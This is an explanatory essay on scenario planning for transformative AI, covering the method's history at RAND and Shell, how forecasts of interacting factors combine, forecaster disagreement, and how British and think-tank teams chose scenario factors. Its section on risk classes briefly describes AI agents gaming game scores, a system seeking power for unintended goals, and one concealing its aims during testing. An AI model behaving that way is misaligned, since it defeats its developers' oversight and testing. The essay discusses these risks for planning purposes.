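# Scenario planning for transformative AI: interacting factors, differing risks and the choice of priorities

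## What scenario planning is and how it came to be used for AI

Scenario planning is a group of methods for testing a decision against several plausible futures instead of a single forecast. Military analysts developed it during the Cold War, an oil company made it famous in the 1970s, and researchers have more recently applied it to artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose a government has a fixed budget for AI safety and three possible uses for it: a ten-year programme of basic research into keeping AI systems under human control, an inspectorate for systems already on the market, and a unit to handle emergencies. If AI progress stalls, the inspectorate is useful, the research has time to proceed and the emergency unit has little to do. If progress accelerates, the research may produce results years after the country needed them. The government's advisers cannot say which will happen, though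 they think a stall is somewhat more likely. A budget designed only for a stall would leave the country badly exposed if progress accelerated. In scenario planning, officials describe both futures, work out what each division of the money would achieve in each, and look for a division that would be acceptable in both. The British government has drawn up its own AI scenarios, which involve more factors than this example.

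### Scenarios, forecasts and threat models

The pace of progress in that example is a factor, meaning a feature of the world that is uncertain and matters to the decision. "Stall" and "accelerate" are its states, the values it can take. A scenario is a description of one plausible future, defined by a combination of states. Convergence Analysis, an AI safety and governance research organisation, gives nearly this definition in its review of scenario methods, and adds that scenarios often include a narrative. Many writers would give the narrative a more central role. Hughes observes in a review of the field's typologies that most treat a scenario as a succession of events through time, and a list of states alone does not give their order.

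Writers on the subject also call factors parameters, dimensions, drivers or critical uncertainties. Some factors are continuous, such as the number of years until a given capability arrives, and others are categorical, such as the type of AI that first has it. Some planners can influence factors that others have to take as given. For example, a small country's ministry may have to treat international safety standards as fixed, while a larger power may be able to bring them about.

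A forecast gives a probability or a date for an outcome, and a prediction is a claim that the outcome will occur. A scenario describes a future that its author considers possible and worth preparing for, without giving it a probability or date or claiming that it will occur. A threat model is narrower, describing a catastrophe and the immediate pathway to it. For example, "progress accelerates while two countries race each other" is a scenario in which several threat models, or none, could come true.

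Planners use scenarios under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how probable the outcomes are. AI seems to fit this description, since experts and experienced forecasters have debated its dangers for months without converging. Ideally, a strategy would work in every scenario, but most work in some and fail in others, so planners also need forecasts of which scenarios are more likely. Convergence Analysis therefore presents scenario planning and forecasting as complements, with scenarios helping to identify the questions forecasters should answer.

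### From nuclear war to oil

According to SRI's *Scenario planning*, most accounts trace the method to Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) describes how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The sequences resembled plot synopses, which is what "scenario" meant at the time. Kahn insisted that they were hypothetical and gave them no probabilities.

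Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* lists the advantages claimed for the technique. Scenarios counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the year 2000 will look like 1965. They force analysts to work through details that an abstract discussion would let them skip. They also let a reader see how psychological, economic, political and military factors interact, which is the advantage that matters most for AI. One objection is that a scenario may be so remote from reality that it misleads. *The Use of Scenarios* replies that nobody is using the scenario to predict, and that critics cannot be sure it departs from a reality that is still unknown. This reply is only half convincing, because a story that nobody offered as a prediction can still change a minister's sense of what is likely, and the same text recommends scenarios partly because they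 are dramatic and persuasive.

Business planners adopted the method because their forecasts had stopped working. In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and, in effect, assumed more of the same. A longer-range study then indicated that expansion could not continue and that the oil market would swing in favour of sellers. Shell asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company, who knew of Kahn's approach, then tried it out, as Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios*.

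Shell's planners faced two large uncertainties in France. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil there, might be plentiful or scarce, and the government might keep or liberalise rules that held down Shell's market share. Two factors with two states each gave four scenarios, which the planners set out as a grid. This grid has become the standard form of the method. Koessler and Schuett (2023) illustrate it in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* with almost the same example, using gas supply and government policy as the two factors.

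Wack thought little of the result, because combining obvious uncertainties had produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". A later set of four scenarios for the whole group was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top management could not act on it either. The planners then used the exercise to separate what was really uncertain from what was already settled, which proved more useful. Wack compared what was settled to a flood on the Ganges. After heavy rain on the upper river, anyone can say that the flood will reach the towns downstream within days. The planners next studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. Under every scenario, Iran's reserves would shrink quickly relative to its output, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices.

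Shell adopted scenario planning throughout the group in 1973. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Wack, his colleague Edward Newland and their team had "to some extent" envisioned the decade's oil crises, though it adds that the practice was never really about predicting the future. The story has greatly helped the method's reputation, but it is one company's experience, told largely by the people who ran the programme, and there is no similar firm to compare it with.

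### An AI grid and what it leaves out

The same construction carries over to AI easily. In its review of methods, Convergence Analysis crosses two factors. One comes from the economist Anton Korinek and concerns when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning systems that match or exceed humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The other comes from the AI developer Anthropic and concerns how hard it is to make such systems safe. Each factor has three states, which gives nine scenarios. Dropping "business as usual" from the first factor and the intermediate level of difficulty from the second leaves four. With a note in each of what it might mean for the government's budget, they form a grid like Wack's:

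| | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety proves easy | Inspectors learn from small failures; the research programme may prove unnecessary | Known techniques suffice, provided developers use them |
| Safety proves hard | The research programme has time to pay off | Research comes too late; emergency powers and delay matter most |

The grid does show how its own two factors combine. If safety is easy, having 20 years to prepare may not be better than having five, even though more time looks better when considered alone. Convergence Analysis points out that the expected benefits of AI may be positive in that case, and people might then prefer to have them sooner. An analyst who rated each factor separately would miss this.

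The grid leaves out every other factor, and the most awkward omission is competition between developers. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety is easy, which is the top right corner of the grid. If the leading developers cooperate, they apply the known techniques and the risk is low. If they race, each has a reason to skip precautions that take time, and the safety problem can go unsolved even though it is easy. The government would want to spend its money quite differently in these two futures, yet the grid puts both in one box. Adding a third factor with two states would separate them and double the number of scenarios to eight. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at around four to six factors, depending on how many states each has.

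### The move to AI

An early use of scenarios for AI was to clarify the vague term "transformative AI". The term means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, but sources disagree about the threshold. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) set it at AI that replaces humans for at least half of economically useful work. They judged this still too ambiguous to forecast, so they split it into five scenarios. In three of them, specialised systems can together do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. In the other two, broadly capable systems can do 90% or 99% of these tasks.

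A survey on these scenarios at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 received 164 complete responses. The median respondent gave even odds of the 50% scenario within 10 years, the specialised 90% scenario within 25, the broadly capable 90% scenario within 32.5, and both 99% scenarios within 50. The ranges were wide. For a broadly capable system at 99%, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 30 years and a 90% chance within 100. Answers also differed significantly between conferences, which is a reason to be careful with any single date.

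These five scenarios are end points that differ in what AI can do. They leave out who controls it, how governments respond and which policy would work best. Later work added those elements. Koessler and Schuett recommended scenario analysis to companies trying to build AGI, as one of several techniques borrowed from other industries, but warned that there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way actually occur.

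In 2024, Convergence Analysis launched the most explicit scenario planning programme for AI, a research agenda called AI Clarity. It divided the work into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them. It focused especially on transformative AI arriving within about ten years, because society would then have the least time to prepare. Convergence Analysis also warned that a detailed scenario could reveal a quicker route to advanced AI or attract investment to it.

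In a companion piece, Convergence Analysis gave three reasons for choosing transformative AI as the milestone: the concept is broad but well defined, it focuses on effects on society, and it does not depend on any particular form of AI. The last two reasons are convincing. A dictatorship that used AI to entrench itself permanently would transform society even if no system outperformed humans in every domain, and a milestone tied to human-level ability would miss it. The claim that the concept is well defined is more doubtful. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI that *causes* significant, irreversible change across society, while a definition it quotes from the research group Epoch covers AI that *would* cause such change if widely deployed. Under Epoch's definition, the milestone can arrive years before society changes. Convergence Analysis warns that the date of development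 is not the same as the date of transformation, so a scenario needs to specify which date it uses.

### Four classes of risk

A scenario also has to specify what could go wrong, because money that reduces one kind of harm may not reduce another. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) sorts the risks from advanced AI into four classes.

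Misuse is intentional harm, such as faster cyberattacks or faked video. Accidents are unintended failures for which one could, in principle, blame the system or its developer. Agential risk comes from systems that pursue goals of their own. A mild form has already appeared in games, where AI agents learned to collect points while ignoring the purpose of the game. In a severe form, a capable system would gather resources and power to pursue a goal its makers never meant to give it. Structural risk arises from how AI and its surroundings shape each other, often with nobody at fault. For instance, states that automate the systems around their nuclear forces may lose confidence in deterrence even if no weapon malfunctions.

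Agential risk is often called loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses that term for scenarios in which advanced AI comes to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The terms are not quite equivalent, because agential risk refers to a cause, while loss of control refers to a result that can have other causes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level. On that view, people can lose some control to AI far less capable than the systems usually discussed.

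The classes overlap elsewhere too. Koessler and Schuett use three and count misaligned goals as accidents. Even Kilian and colleagues combined accidents and misaligned goals in a single category, "failures", when they asked experts to rate the dominant risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a separate category for dangerous capabilities because these can cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. There is still a practical case for keeping agential risk separate, because testing before release is a natural defence against accidents, but a system with its own aims might conceal them during the test.

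### The steps of the method

Versions of scenario planning differ in detail, but a full exercise for AI runs roughly as follows.

1. The planners state the decision they face and how far ahead it reaches.
2. They choose the factors that matter to it and list the states each can take.
3. They discard combinations of states that cannot occur in the same future, a test known as a consistency check.
4. They judge how strongly each remaining state favours or hinders the others.
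5. They select a handful of scenarios that differ in ways that matter and write each one up as a course of events.
6. They compare the four classes of risk across the scenarios, asking how likely, severe and preventable each is in each.
7. They test the options against every scenario and set priorities, usually favouring robust options, which do acceptably well in many of them.
8. They name signposts, observable developments that would show which scenario is approaching, and revise the plan when one appears.

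## Why separate forecasts are not enough when factors interact

Checking which states can coexist and judging how they influence one another is laborious. Planners could skip this work if they could forecast each factor separately and combine the results. Advocates of scenarios give two reasons why this fails, often without distinguishing them. The first is that factors interact, so even accurate probabilities for each factor do not give the probability of a combination. The second is deep uncertainty, which means that nobody has trustworthy probabilities even for a single factor. Forecasters can do much to account for interaction by asking different questions, but deep uncertainty is harder to remove.

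### Combining two forecasts

Suppose forecasters give fast AI progress a 40% chance and intense rivalry between states a 50% chance. Suppose also that catastrophe has a 30% chance if both occur and no chance otherwise. These figures are not enough to calculate the risk of catastrophe, because it also depends on how likely fast progress and rivalry are to occur together.

They cannot occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs at all, so the chance of both is at most 40%. They might also never coincide, since 40% and 50% add up to less than 100%, which leaves room for each to happen in futures where the other does not. In general, if A has probability p and B has probability q, then

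max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

The lower bound is above zero only when p and q add up to more than 1. With chances of 70% and 60%, for example, both must occur in at least 30% of futures. In the example with 40% and 50%, the chance of both is between 0 and 40%, and the risk of catastrophe is between 0 and 12%.

| If progress is fast, rivalry | Chance of both | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
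| never occurs | 0% | 0% |
| has the same 50% chance as before | 20% | 6% |
| has an 80% chance | 32% | 9.6% |
| always occurs | 40% | 12% |

Multiplying 40% by 50% gives the chance of both fast progress and rivalry only if the two are independent, meaning that fast progress makes rivalry neither more nor less likely. On that assumption, the chance of both is 20%, and a 30% chance of harm when they occur together makes the risk 6%. The assumption is doubtful, because states that see AI advancing quickly may race to get ahead or may be frightened into a deal. Depending on how progress affects rivalry, a government deciding how much to spend on a treaty to end the rivalry could be buying a reduction in risk of as much as 12 percentage points or none.

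Published forecasts are also hard to combine because a forecast of one factor often contains an unstated assumption about another. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, found this problem in its own forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that they had not made clear whether their dates described when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if only technical limits held them back. Some of the forecasters had assumed only technical limits, although the group's supplementary material implied that the dates were for actual arrival. The group's dates now assume no deliberate slowdown. Anyone who had combined the earlier dates with a separate forecast of government intervention might have counted the intervention twice or left it out.

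### More factors

The number of missing probabilities grows quickly as factors are added. Two yes-or-no factors have four combinations, and nine have 2⁹, or 512. The probabilities of all the combinations must add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the others. A complete description of nine factors therefore needs 511 numbers, while separate forecasts of the factors supply only nine.

Forecasting every pair of factors would help, but it would not show how likely three or more are to occur together. If three factors each have a 50% chance, and any two of them occur together 25% of the time, as they would if independent, all three may still occur together in a quarter of futures or in none. In the first case, there are four equally likely futures, one with all three factors and three with a different single factor each. In the second case, one of the four futures has none of the factors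 and the other three each have a different pair. The forecasts for each factor and each pair are the same in both cases, but a catastrophe that needed all three factors would be a serious possibility in the first and impossible in the second.

Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, gives a much larger figure. He imagines a policymaker who wants to protect a country from AI risks and considers only three factors: computer hardware, regulation and the rate of AI development. With ten possible states for each, he arrives at 10¹²⁰ possible worlds. Three factors with ten states each have only 1,000 combinations, so he appears to be counting the different rules by which hardware and regulation, separately and together, might determine the rate of development. If so, most of the figure comes from not knowing how the system works. This is deep uncertainty, and it would remain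 even if the policymaker had a probability for every state.

Analysts usually simplify the problem. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European Union competition law in which Hua and Belfield chose factors with 486 possible combinations, then assessed the law against each factor mostly on its own. This kept the work manageable, but it could not reveal a case in which the law works under rapid AI development or with a large number of developers, but fails when the two occur together.

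### Conditional forecasts as a remedy

The table above already contains the obvious remedy. Instead of asking only how likely rivalry is, one can ask how likely it is *if progress is fast*. This is a conditional forecast, and it gives the missing number directly:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If forecasters answer 80% to this one extra question, the chance of both is 40% × 80%, or 32%, and the risk is 9.6%, a single figure instead of a range.

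Larger problems can be handled with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it directly influences. The network also includes a probability for each state of a factor, given the states of the factors that point to it. If nine yes-or-no factors form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before, 17 numbers describe the whole system, one for the first factor and two for each of the other eight. If every factor from the third onwards has two direct influences, the total is 31. Both totals are far below the 511 needed without simplifying assumptions, but the modeller has to justify each missing arrow, because it is a claim that one factor has no direct effect on another. Researchers have built causal models of AI risk of this kind.

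Interaction between factors is therefore a good argument against forecasting each one separately, but not against forecasting altogether. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that forecasters ask more conditional questions, because an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

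METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot of this kind on AI with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). The participants were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. They were asked how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how this would affect society. One aim was to find out where the experts disagreed most. Because the pilot had only 18 participants, it is better evidence that people can answer such questions than that their answers are accurate.

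Questioning people about hundreds of combinations of factors is slow and expensive, but AI forecasters may soon make it cheap. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody would ask human forecasters to work through them all, whereas an AI forecaster could do so for a somewhat larger computing bill. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI systems still fell short of the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but expected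 gradual improvement.

A conditional forecast can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose forecasters expect little risk of catastrophe if states sign an AI treaty. They may think the treaty would reduce the risk, or that only states already on good terms would sign it. An official deciding whether to pursue the treaty needs to know its effect, which the conditional forecast alone does not show. If forecasters compare futures with and without the treaty in which relations between states are equally good, the difference in risk comes closer to the treaty's own effect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasters can distinguish conditional from causal questions by having them predict a computer strategy game. Unlike with a real treaty, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens.

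### Whether anyone has the probabilities

Conditional forecasting still requires someone to supply the numbers, which is difficult under deep uncertainty. Writers who apply that term to AI mainly cite how widely forecasters disagree and how often they have been wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a large panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and outperformed the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75%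 chance by 2065. The superforecasters' corresponding date was 2047.

The first of those dates, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives this century. The chance of that is 80% on these figures, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. If we treat the median answers as though they came from one person, the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

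Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much earlier dates, and they have revised them repeatedly during 2026. One milestone they forecast is the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

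The forecasters were answering different questions. The panel was predicting a future agreement among its members about a system sold at a limited price, in a world where governments might intervene. The AI Futures Project set intervention aside, and its members had seen six more months of evidence. Even so, a 25% chance by 2039 is far from a 35–65% chance before 2028, and the differences in wording and timing seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

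Recent evidence does not settle the matter either. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, responded to the same news as the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects much of the evidence behind forecasts of short timelines. He argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. On OpenAI's figures, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts had projected. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about which measurements show the pace of progress, so they disagree about how to model progress as well as about the date.

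### Disagreement that definitions do not explain

Perhaps forecasters would agree if they used the same definitions. The usual example is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who discuss the survey, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would make a long delay understandable.

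The wording of the survey casts doubt on this explanation. AI Impacts, the research group behind it, defined the first milestone as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply. Neither definition requires anyone to deploy the machines. If occupations consist of tasks, AI that met the first definition should come close to meeting the second, yet the medians were 69 years apart. The respondents seem to have been reacting to the words "task" and "occupation" at least as much as predicting two different events. Sarma and colleagues also report that the framing of the question can shift answers by ten to 15 years under a single definition. AI Impacts sometimes asked for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability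 and sometimes for the probability by a given year, and someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about definitions but that a substantial part is not. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement among experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Across all the questions, the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each accounted for about half of the total variation. Averaging the forecasts hides that disagreement. If everyone on a panel gives an event a 50% chance, the average is the same as if half the members are sure it will happen and half are sure it will not, but a government would have good reason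 to treat the two panels differently.

Debate may not help much either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar and the institute describe. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast catastrophic risks in four stages, with rewards for both accuracy and persuading one another. The experts began with much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and the two groups were still far apart at the end. The estimates are now old, but the lasting disagreement is still relevant.

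### The forecasting record

When forecasters disagree strongly, some must be wrong, but one group might still have a record good enough to follow. In an early test, a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the platform's predictions only narrowly beat chance, according to an analysis that Convergence Analysis cites. Another analysis, of different AI questions, was more favorable, though it also found AI harder to predict than most subjects.

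More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, experts and Todd himself had mostly expected too little. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already scored 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to formally validate the result.

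In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, AI nearly reached the year-end forecasts within three weeks. The institute asked forecasters to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

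Astral Codex Ten reports two of the possible explanations for this record. The misses may amount to a single error that shows up in many questions, since progress in one AI capability tends to accompany progress in others. In that case, forecasters could do better next time without changing their methods. Alternatively, good forecasters' habit of starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly may work badly for AI. Todd's account of his own mistakes fits both explanations. He could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends.

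Some forecasts were too slow, but Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on total economic output and employment so far. A forecaster who had foreseen the progress in mathematics and assumed that the economy would change along with it would have been wrong about the economy.

Explicit models have had trouble too. In November 2026, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Outcomes that unlikely do occur, and METR said it would not be surprised if the total speed-up were as low as 1.3, which would make the miss much smaller. The forecasters still took the result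 as a sign that their model was wrong and began looking for the error. The 4% figure covered only uncertainty within the model, not the chance that the model itself was wrong.

### The case for using probabilities anyway

A defender of forecasting can accept all of this and still object to the conclusion, because people have to act, and their actions imply probabilities whether or not they write them down. Suppose a government can spend £10 million on an emergency unit that would prevent a £200 million loss if fast progress and state rivalry coincide, and would do nothing otherwise. On expected cost alone, the unit is worth buying if the chance of both is above 5%. The government must either buy the unit or not, so even if it declares the situation deeply uncertain, it will act as though the chance were either above or below 5%.

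This objection is sound. The separate forecasts of 40% and 50% left the chance of both anywhere between 0 and 40%, but to decide about the unit, officials need only judge whether rivalry has more than a one-in-eight chance if progress is fast, because 40% × 12.5% is 5%. People who would never agree on whether the figure is 30% or 80% could still agree that it is more than one in eight, so their disagreement may not affect the decision.

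If the government cares about nothing but expected cost, buying the unit shows only that it puts the chance above 5%, which could mean 6% or 40%. A ministry that especially fears disasters might buy the unit at 2%. If the purchase is a compromise between departments with different aims, there may be no single set of beliefs behind it.

Some questions about AI are more uncertain than others. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power, investment and the returns to larger models have predictive value, and they note that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. That agreement is evidence, though weaker than it looks because the methods share some weaknesses. A planner can reasonably put a probability on next year's supply of computing power, but it is much harder to forecast how two governments would respond to a system that nobody has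 built yet. At Shell, Wack similarly separated what was already settled from what was uncertain. Deep uncertainty seems best understood as a feature of particular questions about AI, and planners can argue separately about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios when making decisions.

### What scenarios can still add

If forecasters can use conditional questions to handle interaction, and can attach at least rough probabilities to most things, scenarios need some other justification. Convergence Analysis proposes that scenarios help to identify which questions to forecast, since there are 511 numbers to estimate and limited time. In the example of progress and rivalry, writing out the four combinations shows that only one carries any risk. Forecasters can then concentrate on how likely rivalry is if progress is fast, and ignore how likely it is if progress is slow.

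Once a Bayesian network exists, it is probably a better way than scenario planning to choose questions for forecasters. Analysts vary each number in the network, see which changes would alter the decision, and send forecasters to work on those. But this method can only rank questions already in the network, and Pilditch points out that analysts do not know which relevant factors they have missed. They also cannot correct for the gap by lowering their confidence by a fixed amount, because the futures they left out may differ systematically from those they included. Writing a detailed account of how a crisis would unfold may reveal a missing factor, such as an official who has no legal power to act, but it may also fail to, because the people writing it have blind spots of their own. Convergence Analysis argues for scenario planning on general grounds and does not compare the resulting questions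 with questions chosen another way.

Current AI forecasters offer a little evidence that describing a future is a separate task from estimating its probability. Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute what an AI forecaster does when told to assume very fast AI progress. They said it raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out what such a world would be like. Someone has to work that out before the conditional forecasts are very informative.

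Zvi's advice on 2027 shows how a person can hold a definite forecast and still plan with scenarios. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving that year is somewhat less than 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and also bad if it has no fallback if the crucial events come later. Both criteria would still apply if he raised his estimate to 60%.

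## Choosing the factors and discarding combinations that cannot hold together

Before planners can work out what a future with very fast AI progress would be like, they have to decide which of its features to describe. Three teams have recently done this, one in the British government, one at a think tank and one at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They chose noticeably different factors, and each left out some possible futures in producing a readable set of scenarios.

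### What makes a good factor

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) uses five factors: AI capability, access to AI systems, safety, how widely people use AI, and global cooperation. The office looked for factors that are both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. Planners can include an important but settled factor in every scenario, as Wack did with Iran's shrinking oil reserves, and leave out an uncertain factor that would not change the decision.

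The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that published its scenarios in 2025, tied a factor's importance more closely to whether it would change large decisions, such as where to direct billions in AI investment or what an international agreement should contain. It started with 25 candidates, of which its published tables show 22, and kept nine. Ten of the others were "upstream", meaning they matter mainly through their effect on something else, and three were "downstream", meaning they are mainly consequences. A shortage of chips is upstream because it would delay the automation of AI research. Job loss is downstream because, in the centre's view, it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

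The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the earlier set, treats job loss differently. It includes two scenarios with equally capable AI, but unemployment stays stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. If both are plausible, capability alone does not determine job loss. A labour ministry would have to include job loss as a factor, though a team advising on AI treaties might still leave it out.

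Dropping upstream factors is also risky because they are often the ones a government can act on. The Centre for Future Generations dropped AI companies' security against theft because it matters mainly through other factors, such as whether powerful models become public. Yet a government can order companies to guard their models better, while it has no such direct control over a downstream factor like the size of the lead over China. Planners can leave a factor like security out of the scenarios without much harm, provided they include it as an option when they test possible actions.

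Both teams also wanted factors that are independent of one another. Taken literally, this requirement is odd, because a main reason for using scenarios is that factors interact. Neither team meets it. The Government Office for Science lists how its own factors affect each other. For example, it expects low cooperation to reduce security, because states that are racing each other tend to disregard precautions.

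It makes more sense to require only that the state of one factor not determine the state of another, either by definition or so reliably that the second adds no information. The office's original factor for use covered both how widely people use AI and how that affects their jobs. A future in which everyone uses AI and keeps their job had no clear place on that scale. In 2026 the office made job displacement a separate factor so that planners could describe such a future.

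### Givens and levers

A factor that one planner has to accept may be a decision for another. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can use them to test policies. If a scenario included a British licensing law, a department could not use it to see what happens without one. The scenarios do include other governments' policies. In the scenario called Take-Off, the leading American AI companies have consolidated into a public-private partnership that controls access to the most advanced systems. British officials have to take that partnership as given, but American officials could decide against it, so they would have to remove it before using the scenario to test their own policies.

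Leaving out British policy makes the scenarios less realistic. In the original edition, the Government Office for Science admitted that it is implausible that the British government would do nothing before 2030, so each scenario is unlikely in at least one respect by design. The omission seems justified because it makes it possible to test policies, but readers should not treat the scenarios as descriptions of where Britain is heading.

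Planners can easily mistake a factor they cannot influence for one whose state they know. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the question for the health system was how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. According to a case study by the Government Office for Science, the department then selected the three scenarios with the more capable AI. The department has little influence over AI capability, but that does not mean capability will be high. If a staffing plan depends on AI doing much of the work, planners cannot use those three scenarios to test what happens to the plan if progress slows.

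### General morphological analysis

With two factors, planners can draw a grid. With more, both the British team and the Centre for Future Generations used general morphological analysis, which lists every combination of factor states and removes those whose states are incompatible.

Three factors with two states each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For example, AI progress could stall or accelerate, one developer could be a year ahead of the rest or several could be level, and the weights of the world's most capable system (the numbers that make up the trained model) could be public or secret.

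The planners then carry out a consistency check, also called cross-consistency assessment, in which they ask whether each pair of states can occur in the same future. Public weights cannot occur alongside a developer that is a year ahead, because its rivals could download the best system. Excluding this pair removes two combinations, one in which progress stalls and one in which it accelerates. All the other pairs are possible, though some look unusual, so six combinations remain. Finally, the planners group combinations that would call for the same decision. If they are deciding how to police misuse, for example, they might merge the futures in which the weights are secret, whether one developer leads or several do.

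Checking pairs saves work only when there are many combinations. With n factors of k states each, there are kⁿ combinations and k² × n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states.

| Factors and states | Combinations | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 factors, 2 states | 32 | 40 |
| 9 factors, 2 states | 512 | 144 |
| 6 factors, 5 states | 15,625 | 375 |

If each factor has two states, ruling out one pair of states removes a quarter of all combinations. Checking pairs therefore narrows the set quickly, but one mistaken judgement can wrongly discard a quarter of it. Three states can also be compatible in every pair but impossible together, so the Centre for Future Generations checked some groups of three as well. Similarly, forecasts for every pair of three factors do not show how likely a combination of all three is.

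### The British scenarios

The British team built its original set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and published it in 2025. The team gave each of its five factors two plausible extremes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It then tested the extremes against one another and cut the combinations to 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

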